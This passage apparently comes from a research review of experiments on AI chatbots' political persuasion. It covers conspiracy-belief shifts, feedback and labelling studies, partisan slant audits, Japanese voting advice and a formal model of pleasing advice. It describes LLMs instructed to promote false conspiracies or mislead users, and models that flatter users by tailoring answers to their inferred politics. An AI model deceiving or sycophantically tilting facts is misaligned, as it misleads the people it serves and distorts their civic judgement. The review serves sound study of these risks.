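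In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human. Waldron describes how an AI's arguments against conspiracy theories worked even on people who thought they were talking to a human expert. Any extra authority that people give an AI because it is an AI therefore explains little of its persuasive effect.

The other reading is that people defer to the AI on factual premises and then reason from them. For example, a citizen might come to support a higher minimum wage because a chatbot convinces her that job losses would be half what she had thought. She reasons soundly and still weighs the considerations herself, but she has only the chatbot's word for the new estimate.

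In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An LLM then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Nearly all the theories were false, yet people rated the arguments for them as stronger than the arguments against them. Costello and colleagues conclude that people cannot check claims in the middle of a conversation, so a false claim that looks like a fact persuades them much as a true one does. People who trusted AI more also moved further in whichever direction it argued.

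The AI still had some advantage when it argued for the truth. Shifts of 40 points or more were over twice as common when it argued against a theory as when it argued for one. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, the effect of arguing for a theory fell to 4.6 points, while the effect of arguing against one stayed at 11.0. But a model can still mislead people with mostly true statements. For example, if three of ten studies find small job losses from a higher minimum wage, a chatbot can describe those three accurately and leave out the other seven.

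The two readings are compatible, and the evidence on premises is hard to explain without deference. The findings on source identity are consistent with deference, because people ordinarily believe a stranger who cites a figure in a polite conversation, and so may trust a human's claims as readily as an AI's. Deference on facts is more troubling here than in most cases, because people usually rely on others' facts on the assumption that those others are trying to be accurate, whereas these chatbots' goal was to win the argument.

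People could also treat the number of claims as a sign that an argument is right. Someone who loses track after the tenth statistic may conclude that a case with so many statistics is probably right. She would then be deferring to how the argument looks, much as Landes and colleagues suggest people do with moral advice.

A cleaner test would tell people after the conversation that a third of the chatbot's claims were false, without saying which or offering counterarguments. Opinions should then fall back if they rest on the chatbot's word and hold if they rest on what people already knew. Costello's team came close to this test when they told people that the AI had misled them and had it rebut its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. But the rebuttal also gave people new reasons to change their minds, so the result doesn't show how much of the fall came from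 learning that the source was unreliable.

### From paid experiments to ordinary life

Most participants were online survey-takers whom researchers paid to hold the conversation, and getting people to start one is harder outside a survey. For their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues advertised through Meta and offered a dollar for talking to their chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, only 73 wrote at least two messages. The researchers also asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%.

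That discount would reduce a 10-point effect to 1.4 points, but it may be too large for chatbots. The experts were judging video advertisements, which interrupt something else, whereas a voter who opens a chatbot to ask about a ballot measure is already attentive. Getting attention is therefore a bigger problem for a campaign that has to attract people to its own chatbot than for an assistant that people already use.

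However, such assistants are not normally instructed to persuade. When people research an issue with an ordinary chatbot, the effects seem to be much smaller. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, a chatbot shifted opinions about as much as a search engine did. The 10-point figure therefore describes what an LLM can do when someone directs it to change minds on a single proposal, and does not apply to every political question people ask.

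Nobody in these experiments argued against the chatbot, either. In an election, a voter who hears the chatbot's case will also hear from opponents, journalists and friends. Costello's corrections show that the effect of a persuasive conversation can be undone, at least when the rebuttal comes straight afterwards and addresses the same claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing the chatbot's instructions roughly halved its effect, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that a general warning gives some protection. Opposing arguments should weaken the chatbot's effect least on obscure questions such as a local ballot measure, where the chatbot may be the only source a voter consults.

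How long the effects last also matters, because a shift in opinion in June will do little to change a November election if it has worn off by then.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration policy, US (Chen and colleagues, 2025) | 5 weeks | about 40% to 57%, depending on the measure |
| Policy issues, UK (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
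| Harris and Trump, US (Lin and colleagues, 2025) | over a month | about a third |
| Policy issues, UK (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

In the last of these, the AI's immediate effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither were the effects of the AI and the humans on charitable giving. The AI's remaining effect is small, but it is still evidence that people had not merely told the researchers what the researchers seemed to want to hear. It also counts a little against the idea that the AI had overwhelmed people with claims they never properly considered. Psychologists expect opinions formed that way to fade faster than others, but the opinions the AI had changed faded no faster than those the human persuaders had changed.

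These figures mostly describe people who had one conversation on an issue. Someone who returns to the subject each week might have the effect renewed before it fades, but might also tire of the argument or catch the chatbot in a mistake. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

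## When do people rely on AI more, and when less?

Whether people rely on a chatbot less after catching it in a mistake seems to depend on whether anyone confirms the mistake. Researchers have also tested "AI-generated" labels, claims that an AI favours one party, and warnings that someone may have told it to persuade. Some of these experiments measured policy attitudes, while others used science puzzles or news headlines.

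### Finding out whether the AI was right

Jones and colleagues tested the effect of feedback in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an LLM told to argue for a particular answer, and answered again. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" LLM always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one for the wrong answer. Only some participants learned the right answer after each conversation. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much the LLM's record influenced participants.

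In the experiment with 420 students, the LLM argued in the fifth conversation against a correct answer that the student had given with high confidence (95% on average). The table shows how many students adopted the wrong answer after a conversation.

| | LLM right four times | LLM wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

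The 10-point difference in the bottom row could easily be chance, so without feedback the LLM's track record had no detectable effect. An LLM that had been wrong every time still persuaded nearly half of the students to abandon a correct answer.

Feedback protected students from a bad LLM adviser, but it also made them more likely to follow a good one when it was wrong. Students who learned that the LLM had been right four times gave up their correct answer in 67% of cases, compared with 38% for students who had the same helpful LLM but no feedback. Each group had only about 50 students, but chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

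Feedback on the LLM's errors gave less protection to people who were unsure of their answer. In an earlier experiment with 123 students, the last question was among those they felt least sure about. Even after learning that the LLM had been wrong four times, 61% took its answer. Many of them were close to guessing, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. In a matching experiment without feedback, 89% took the unhelpful LLM's answer and 90% took the helpful one's.

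Students without feedback noticed that the unhelpful LLM made incorrect statements more often, rating it 4.0 on a seven-point frequency scale and the helpful one 3.0. Yet they relied on both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people who doubt an answer may need outside confirmation before they start to doubt the adviser. Even students who got feedback could not tell why the unhelpful LLM kept failing. They rated honest error and deliberate instruction about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the cause was instruction.

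People relied on the LLM even before it had built up a good record. In the last experiment, which recruited US adults online, participants adopted the LLM's answer in 83% of first conversations where the two disagreed, compared with 50% when the adviser was another participant. A perfect record then increased reliance on the LLM much more than reliance on a person. By the final conversation, 90% followed an LLM that had always been right and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%. Dietvorst's participants, who lost faith in a forecasting model after seeing it err, had also seen the right answers.

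Policy questions rarely provide this kind of feedback, even on factual questions. A chatbot might predict that a higher minimum wage will eliminate 50,000 jobs. Two years later, employment will have changed for many reasons, and economists and parties will disagree about how much of the change the wage increase caused. If people behave as these students did, a chatbot that gives bad political advice could keep its influence for a long time.

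The 48% figure is a poor guide to how often that advice would succeed, though. The students had no money at stake, and the questions were about billiard balls, which are not a partisan subject. Conversations moved their confidence by 39 points on average, while the largest experiment on policy opinions moved people who disagreed with the AI by about 15 points. Jones and colleagues doubt that their results extend to subjects on which people hold strong views tied to their identity.

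A good record on simple facts might also lead people to rely on AI more for harder questions. A user who repeatedly gets correct answers she can check, such as tax thresholds and polling hours, may rely on the chatbot more when she asks whether a tax is fair. In the experiments, a record on one puzzle affected how much people relied on advice about another, but the experiments did not test whether a record on facts affects reliance on advice about values.

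### Knowing that it is an AI

Regulators have concentrated on making sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. The European Union's AI Act has required this of chatbot providers since 2 August 2026. But knowing that a policy message came from an AI seems to make very little difference.

The labelling experiment by Gallegos and colleagues suggests that an AI label has at most a small effect on persuasion. The average shift in that experiment was 9.74 points, and the 95% interval for the label's effect, compared with no label, ran from 1.7 points less persuasion to 2.0 points more. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment with a live chatbot, the shift was 12.6 points, and the limits for the label's effect were about 2 points in either direction.

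Gallegos and colleagues also tested whether the label affected some people more than others. Knowledge of the policy, party, education and experience with AI made no detectable difference. Among older participants, a message labeled as AI-written was about 3 points less persuasive than the same message credited to a human expert, but this result was barely statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

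Labels may do little in a chatbot window because users already know they are talking to an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one. This would not explain why labels may also do little on written messages, since many readers of unlabelled messages did not guess that an AI had written them. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that factual, logical writing is credible whoever produces it. If so, a label might matter more on a message that depends on the writer's experience, such as a nurse's account of an understaffed ward.

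### When the AI seems to favour the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what happens when people get a clue about which side an AI might be on, which an AI label alone doesn't give them. They surveyed 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful.

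Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

- The control group saw no information about bias.
- Another group read that AI systems may be biased in spite of their developers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not final authorities.
- A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed.
- The last group read the same message along with facts about Sam Altman, who runs the company behind ChatGPT. Republicans learned of his donations to Democrats and saw him photographed with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned of his $1 million gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw him with Trump.

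Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the control group, but by only 0.86 in the group that read about Altman. The message reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). The version without Altman reduced it by 23%, and the general notice about bias had no detectable effect. In the control group, 34% of people gave up the belief altogether, compared with 22% in the group with the strongest message.

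People who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued more than the control group, and they were not noticeably more dismissive. The message worked about equally well on members of both parties and on strong and weak partisans. Its effect also did not clearly vary with how much people said they knew about the topic or how much they trusted AI.

This is some of the better evidence that people partly defer to chatbots on political subjects. The model and its instructions were the same in every group, so its influence must have depended partly on what people believed about the source. The drop in influence could still overstate deference, because people who argued more may have found real weaknesses in ChatGPT's case. Most of ChatGPT's influence also remained, which suggests that apparent neutrality is only part of what makes a chatbot persuasive.

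People discounted ChatGPT's arguments for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. ChatGPT was defending the economists' view, so people who trusted it less ended up with more of the mistaken beliefs. A politician who calls a chatbot biased could make supporters less receptive to propaganda or to a sound correction. The messages also made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

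An AI's apparent politics seems to matter less when people ask it to check a news story. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots. One drew on left-leaning outlets such as the *Guardian* and the other on right-leaning ones such as Fox News, and each had instructions to reflect that side's outlook. In two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale before and after asking a chatbot about each one. Participants used both chatbots in the first study and chose one in the second.

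| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When chatbots wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in it fell about as much as it rose when chatbots correctly called it true. People were harder to convince that a false headline was true, but the chatbots' mistakes still raised their trust in it. Even "unverifiable" verdicts usually lowered trust in both true and false headlines. The figures for wrong verdicts are less certain because the chatbots judged 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, and the ones they got wrong may have been unusual.

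The political distance between a chatbot and a participant had no detectable effect on how much the chatbot reduced trust in false headlines. For true headlines, it mattered only when the news itself was far from the participant's politics. Trust in that news rose less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant. This pattern appeared in the first study but not the second, perhaps because most people in the second chose a chatbot close to their own views. In that study, 89% of liberals and 75% of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. People who can choose their chatbot may rarely use one whose politics would put them off.

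The two research teams gave people different hints about the chatbot's political leaning. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT leaned towards the other party, and ChatGPT then argued against something they believed. In the study by He and colleagues, people had to infer a leaning from the chatbot's sources and answers, and both chatbots were also instructed to cite fact-checking organisations where possible. A conversation about whether to support rent control is more like the ChatGPT experiment, because the user may already have an opinion to defend. But that experiment measured beliefs about how the economy works, not support for policies, so the 28% figure may not apply to whether people support a policy.

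### Warnings about persuasion

Jones's students could not tell whether an LLM was making mistakes or had been told to mislead them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand tested a way to warn people of that possibility in advance. Their notice, a few sentences long, explained that LLMs can have motives other than accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

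Two experiments tested this with 3,208 Americans. People talked with an LLM about housing policy in one experiment and about one of 15 political questions in the other, such as whether the country would have fewer problems if it put more emphasis on traditional family ties. The LLM argued against each person's opinion, or for a randomly chosen side if the person started near the middle. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (95% interval, 37% to 60%).

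When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points, the warning reduced attitude change by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. That is only about a quarter of the 8.4 points by which they estimate the conversations moved people without a warning. The two calculations probably disagree because they weight the topics differently. The warning clearly helped, but the estimate that it halved attitude change is less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

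Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the LLM would take. This worked no better than the general warning, and neither warning noticeably reduced people's trust in AI as a whole.

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, showing people the chatbot's instructions also roughly halved persuasion, and it worked about equally well whether people initially supported or opposed the policy. The reduction was about 6 points on the half of the 60 issues where the researchers expected the chatbot to be less persuasive, and nearly 8 on the other half. People who saw the instructions wrote slightly more messages than those who didn't, so the reduction was not simply due to people leaving early. They also thought worse of the campaign that had supposedly sent the chatbot and supported stronger penalties for it. Campaigns therefore have a reason to hide their instructions or describe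 them misleadingly, and a disclosure rule would need a way to check what they report.

It is unclear why this general warning worked when DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice did not. Both were short, and neither named a party. But the notice described bias as a fault that developers try to correct, whereas the warning said that an LLM might be trying to persuade or manipulate users. People may discount an adviser with an agenda more than one that makes mistakes. The topics and models also differed, so testing this explanation would require showing people one message or the other before the same conversation.

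In all three experiments where warnings or disclosures about persuasion worked, people saw them just before talking to a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Daily users might stop reading a notice that never changes. A warning could also make people reject good information from a chatbot without such instructions. Orchinik and Rand did not test this, although the ChatGPT experiment shows that suspicion can make a truthful argument less persuasive.

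### Knowledge, confidence and political views

People who are sure of their own answer rely on AI less. In Jones's experiments without feedback, LLMs changed 89% of final answers when people's confidence in their answers was low and 44% when it was high.

Confidence made people harder to persuade mainly when they were right. Combining all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that an LLM would persuade 82% of people who were right and 50% confident, but 60% of those who were right and 90% confident. For people who were wrong, the figures were 83% and 77%. Someone who knows why an answer is correct can probably spot the flaw in an argument against it. But confidence was a poor sign of knowledge, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

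Students who rated their knowledge of physics, logic or probability more highly gave more accurate answers at the start, but they were no better at resisting the LLM. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking more seemed slightly better at resisting it. The LLM's success rate was about 4 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in students' scores on this trait. The researchers found this pattern by exploring their data after the experiments.

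Confidence about a puzzle is also different from a strong political opinion. A citizen may be certain that lost jobs matter far more than pay rises but not know how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate. She might reject a chatbot's view of how to weigh jobs against pay but accept its estimate of job losses. None of these experiments separated values from factual estimates, so they cannot show whether strong values make people less likely to defer on facts.

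Evidence on whether moderates are easier to influence is weaker still. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans each talked to one of three chatbots about defence spending. One argued for a cut, one argued for an increase, and one stayed neutral. Participants gave their preferred level of spending on an eight-point scale before and after the conversation.

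Support fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that argued for a cut, fell by 0.25 with the neutral one, and rose by 0.18 with the one that argued for an increase. Only the chatbot that argued for an increase had a clearly different effect from the neutral one, so there is little evidence that the arguments for a cut persuaded people.

Wise and colleagues read the conversations and concluded that moderates and liberals were more open to the chatbots' arguments than conservatives were, but their figures do not clearly support this. The table shows the percentage of each group who raised their preferred spending minus the percentage who lowered it.

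| | Chatbot argued for a cut | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot argued for an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | −24 | 0 | +26 |
| Moderates | −28 | +21 | +10 |
| Conservatives | +11 | +9 | +36 |

Moderates, liberals and conservatives could be equally open to influence, or any one of the groups could be the most open. The gap between the two persuasive chatbots should be widest for the group that is easiest to influence. It was 38 points for moderates, 50 for liberals and 25 for conservatives, but only 18 to 20 moderates used each chatbot, so the margin of error on their gap is about 50 points.

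Wise and colleagues also report that arguments against people's values often strengthened the opinions they were meant to weaken. The neutral chatbot is again the right comparison. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that argued for a cut, 12 raised their preferred spending, but so did 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral one. The researchers also count 32 of the 62 liberals who heard the case for an increase as having hardened their views, but those 32 kept the same preference, and only seven of the 62 lowered theirs.

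The experiment can't show that matching a user's values makes a chatbot more persuasive, either. Both persuasive chatbots had instructions to appeal to fiscal conservatism, so no group heard the same case based on a different value. The final sample also leaves out 178 of the 514 people recruited, some of whom may have quit because they disliked the chatbot's arguments.

The table below summarizes these conditions. Its evidence ratings reflect the experiments' size and design and whether more than one produced the same result. Each rating applies only to the kind of question tested.

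| Condition | Effect on how far people follow the AI | Strength of evidence | Tested on policy attitudes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that the AI was wrong | Less | Strong | No, factual puzzles |
| Learning that the AI was right | More, even when it is then wrong | Moderate | No, factual puzzles |
| Seeing an "AI-generated" label | Little or no change | Strong | Yes |
| Seeing the chatbot's persuasive instructions | About half as much | Moderate, one large experiment | Yes |
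| Reading that LLMs can be prompted to persuade | Less, perhaps by half | Moderate, two experiments by one team | Yes |
| Reading that AI may be biased in general | No detectable change | Weak, one experiment | No, economic beliefs |
| Reading that the AI favours the other party | About a quarter less | Moderate, one large experiment | No, economic beliefs |
| Finding the AI politically distant | Usually little change | Moderate | No, news headlines |
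| Having little confidence in one's own answer | More | Strong, but not randomised | No, factual puzzles |
| Rating oneself an expert | No detectable change | Weak | No, factual puzzles |
| Enjoying effortful thinking | Slightly less | Weak | No, factual puzzles |
| Holding moderate political views | Unclear | Very weak | Yes, defence spending only |

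## Do chatbots push one political view or tell users what they want to hear?

If many people deferred to chatbots that shared a political slant, their opinions would become more similar. Chatbots that instead told users what they wanted to hear would reinforce existing divisions.

Suppose two citizens rate their support for a carbon tax at 20 and 80 out of 100, and each moves a quarter of the way towards a chatbot's advice. If the chatbot recommends a rating of 70 to both, they move to 32.5 and 77.5. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 45, and their average rises from 50 to 55. If it instead recommends that each go ten points further in the direction they already lean, to 10 and 90, they move to 17.5 and 82.5. The gap grows to 65 and the average stays at 50.

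The gap would shrink to 45 no matter what number the chatbot gave them both, even a balanced 50. So if chatbot users move closer together, that alone does not show that the chatbots are slanted.

### What questionnaires measure

Most studies of political slant give an LLM a questionnaire written for people and score its answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1,540 questions from Pew surveys and compared their answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. All six models answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 57% to 63% of the questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

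The models also leaned left on the Political Compass Test, a popular set of 62 statements to agree or disagree with. A general tendency to agree cannot explain this. The test has 36 right-wing statements and only 20 left-wing ones, so a model that mildly agreed with everything would score right of centre.

The researchers then added a sentence before each question to say who was asking, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The table covers the 500 Pew questions with the widest gaps between the parties.

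| Who the model thinks is asking | Share of answers closer to Democrats' (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| No information | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

A single sentence about the user made every model answer more like Republicans than like Democrats. The shift to the left was much smaller, at least partly because the answers started near the left end and had less room to move. Some of the shift to the right may come from following instructions rather than from flattery, since a model could interpret the sentence as a request for a conservative answer.

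Törnberg and Schimmel argue that part of the ordinary leftward slant is sycophancy too. When they asked the models to guess who had sent a question with no introduction, the models nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. The models also predicted 75% of the time that this person wanted to hear the Democrats' answer.

But the slant does not seem to depend much on the models assuming that the user is an academic. On the 30 most partisan questions, telling the models that the asker was a retiree or an ordinary American moved their answers only about 7% as far as saying "conservative Republican" did. Saying that the asker was a student doing civics homework made almost no difference. Most likely, these models have a real leftward slant by default and largely abandon it for users who say they are conservative.

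### Why other methods give different results

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had 10,007 Americans compare anonymous answers from 24 LLMs on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford's business school reports that people thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. People, especially Republicans, saw less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral.

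These perceptions matter because DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people discount a chatbot they believe favours the other party. But they are an imperfect measure of slant, since a reader may call an accurate answer slanted when the facts help one side.

Paired prompts test whether a model treats both sides equally. A researcher might ask for one speech in favour of rent control and another against it, then check whether the model helps as willingly and as well with both. *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) used opposing views in this way to test voting advice in Japan. GPT-5 Mini refused to recommend a party to 21.1% of voters with a right-leaning view and 16.4% of those with a left-leaning one. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published evaluations of political bias in their own models, but these depend on each developer's idea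 of neutrality.

These methods can give the same model different scores because they test different behaviour. Questionnaires usually require a single-letter answer, so a model that would normally set out both sides has to pick one. A model could write equally good speeches for and against rent control and still choose the left-wing answer on a questionnaire. Raters read ordinary prose but judge it by their own idea of the political centre. All these results also come from older models, so they are better evidence of a common pattern than of any current chatbot's slant.

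### Voting advice in Japan's 2026 election

Miyazaki and Hall tested voting advice, which is closer to what voters ask for. In the last week of Japan's election campaign in February 2026, they sent 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each profile included the voter's gender, region and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. Most also included the voter's opinion on the policy issue that mattered most to them. The models had to search the web and recommend one of eleven parties.

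The most influential policy opinions shifted the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographics shifted them by only 0.5 to 7. Other opinions made much less difference. The table shows how much six left-leaning opinions raised the Japanese Communist Party's share of recommendations, compared with profiles that gave no opinion.

| Opinion in the voter's profile | Change in recommendations of the Communist Party (pp, lowest to highest of five models) |
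|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations to politicians | 34 to 100 |
| Keep the pacifist clause of the constitution | 37 to 98 |
| Be cautious about an espionage law | 57 to 92 |
| Seek cooperative relations with China | 0 to 60 |
| Let married couples keep separate surnames | 9 to 48 |
| Remove the consumption tax on food | −7 to 6 |

These voters had choices other than the Communist Party, which holds only about 0.9% of seats in the lower house. On every issue where the Communists took a left-leaning position, at least one other party took the same position, usually the Social Democrats and often the left-wing party Reiwa. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (Hall, 2026) argues that a policy-matching system should have spread its recommendations across several parties.

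When a profile gave no policy opinion, the models showed no common leftward slant. Three of them recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) 41% to 50% of the time, and the other two refused to recommend any party in more than half of cases. The American questionnaires produced different results, but they also used a different task. A model asked to choose a party for an unknown voter has little information to use and may name the largest one.

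### Why the models chose the Communists

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to the sources the models could access. The Communist Party's website is fully open and includes its daily newspaper, *Akahata*, which looks much like an ordinary news site. The party's website was among the most cited sources, and the models often classified *Akahata* as news media when asked. Many of Japan's large newspapers, however, try to block AI companies from collecting their articles. A chatbot may therefore have access to more of a party's own material than independent reporting about it.

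The difference between open and blocked websites can explain only part of the pattern. The two versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, yet they produced some of the strongest shifts towards the Communists. When the researchers repeated the test after the election with web search switched off, the effect weakened substantially in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not in the other models. In a follow-up with newer models, left-leaning opinions raised GPT-5.4's recommendations of the Communists by 56 points with web search and 60 without it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 43 and 42.

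The models could still have learned from the open website's pages during training, or they may match opinions to parties by reputation. For example, the Communists had said in a newspaper survey that they neither supported nor opposed closer ties with China, while the Social Democrats supported them. GPT-5 Mini nevertheless recommended the Communists far more often to voters who wanted closer ties, perhaps because it associates communism with China.

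*LLM Audit Miami*, a set of slides on an American audit of AI voting advice, similarly reports that LLMs respond to voters' worries in line with issue ownership, a party's reputation for handling an issue. The prompts gave only the user's worry about a subject such as crime, taxes, health care or school shootings. A voter who worries about crime may want more police or more youth clubs, so an answer based on party reputation attributes to her an opinion she never gave.

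To separate these explanations, researchers could block the Communist Party's website during web searches and see whether recommendations spread to other parties. They could also train two small models on data that is identical except that one set leaves out the party's pages.

### Matching voters or flattering them

The Japanese results are hard to classify as either slant or sycophancy. The models matched their advice to each voter's opinions. The web-only version of Grok recommended the LDP to about 99% of voters who wanted to amend the constitution and the Communists to about 99% of those who wanted to keep its pacifist clause. But models from competing companies recommended the same party to voters on the left. If many of those voters deferred to the models, the left would unite behind one small party and the distance between left and right would grow.

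Following a voter's opinion is also not necessarily flattery. A good adviser would recommend different parties to people with different values, much as Howell's priest works out what a parishioner's own values imply. The problem is that the models gave a complete verdict based on only one opinion. By contrast, European voting advice websites ask about many issues and compare users' answers with positions that parties and experts have set out in a standard form. Hall notes that Germany's *Wahl-O-Mat* drew over 21 million users in 2021.

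Chatbots can avoid the problem by asking for more information. When Hall asked GPT-5.4 how to vote in a US congressional election, it declined to recommend a candidate, explained the election, and offered to compare the parties' positions with the user's values. Hall objects that it then repeated what candidates claimed without checking it against their records. Although this avoids one kind of slant, the answer is still slanted in another way because the voter hears whatever each campaign has chosen to say.

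This kind of matching will appeal most to voters who know little about the candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Rand, who studies AI persuasion, prepared for a school board election by giving an AI an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asking which candidate was the closest match. An audit of such advice can go out of date quickly. States United's *AI and Elections* found that, during its study for the 2026 midterms, Google's AI replaced written summaries with lists of links, especially for questions about elections. A list of links gives users no verdict to defer to, although its order may still favour some sources.

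### A model of advice that aims to please

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) explains how an AI that aims to please users could distort their beliefs about facts. In the paper's mathematical model, the AI has more information than the user about something that affects how good a policy would be. Its goal combines accuracy with how well off the user believes she is, so it has a reason to tilt its message towards what she would like to believe.

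A simplified example, with invented notation and numbers, shows how this works. A citizen supports a higher minimum wage and hopes that it will cost few jobs. The losses will be either small or large, and she thinks the two equally likely. The AI knows which is true and tells her either "small" or "large". After hearing the message, she has a confidence c, between 0 and 1, that the losses are small. The AI's payoff is:

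payoff = accuracy + k × c

Accuracy is 1 for a true message and 0 for a false one. The number k is the weight on pleasing her, set here at 1.4. If the losses really are small, the true message is also the welcome one, so the AI gives it. If they are large, it has to choose:

- Saying "large" earns 1, because the message is true and c falls to 0.
- Saying "small" earns 1.4 × c, because the message is false but pleasing.

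A naive user believes whatever the AI tells her. When she hears "small", c rises to 1 and the AI earns 1.4, more than it would earn by telling the truth. The AI therefore tells her "small" every time, and she is certain of it even though it is false half the time. A naive opponent of the wage rise, who would like to hear that the losses are large, hears "large" every time. The two users start with the same belief about job losses and end up certain of opposite things.

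A sophisticated user knows the AI's goal and discounts what it tells her. If it always said "small", she would learn nothing from the message and her confidence that losses are small would stay at 0.5. A lie would then earn the AI only 0.7, so it would do better to tell the truth, which earns 1. If it never lied, she would believe it completely, and a lie would earn 1.4. The AI has no reason to change its behaviour when lying and telling the truth both earn 1, which requires her confidence on hearing "small", c, to be 1 / 1.4, or about 0.71. This happens if the AI says "small" in 40% of the cases where losses are large, because c is then 1 / (1 + 0.4).

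The sophisticated user's beliefs are unbiased on average. But she hears "small" 70% of the time and is then only 71% sure it is true, whereas an honest AI would have told her the answer every time. Egorov and Sonin reach the same general conclusion, that sophisticated people can correct for the predictable bias but still learn less. In their model, unlike in this example, greater sophistication can even make the AI's messages less informative.

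They also find that better-informed people get more accurate and less tilted advice. A pleasing estimate does little to cheer up someone who already knows the research on job losses, so the AI has less to gain from giving one.

The distortion matters most when people's preferences conflict with their beliefs. A supporter of the wage rise who fears large losses has more to gain from a comforting answer, and more to lose if it is false, than one who already expects small losses and needs little reassurance. The distortion matters less when chatbots repeat what users already think, although people often worry about such echo chambers.

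Researchers could also use the model to design a better test of real chatbots, varying what a user wants separately from what she believes. For example, they could compare a user who supports the wage rise and expects large losses with one who supports it and expects small losses. Egorov and Sonin show that such comparisons can reveal how much an AI's answers depend on the facts, even when researchers cannot change the facts. Törnberg and Schimmel's introductions cannot separate wishes from beliefs, since "conservative Republican" suggests both.

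### What sycophantic advice does to people's choices

A sycophantic chatbot does not necessarily make people more extreme. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including supporting public policies, sharing money and forecasting stock prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary AI, one instructed to be more sycophantic, or no AI at all, before making a final decision.

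The ordinary AI was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the user's leaning than when it opposed it. Yet compared with no chat, talking to the AI brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to push those choices further apart.

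The more sycophantic version favoured supporting arguments by 59 points and weakened this effect, but it did not leave people detectably further apart than not chatting at all. People also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version, which gives developers one reason not to increase flattery.

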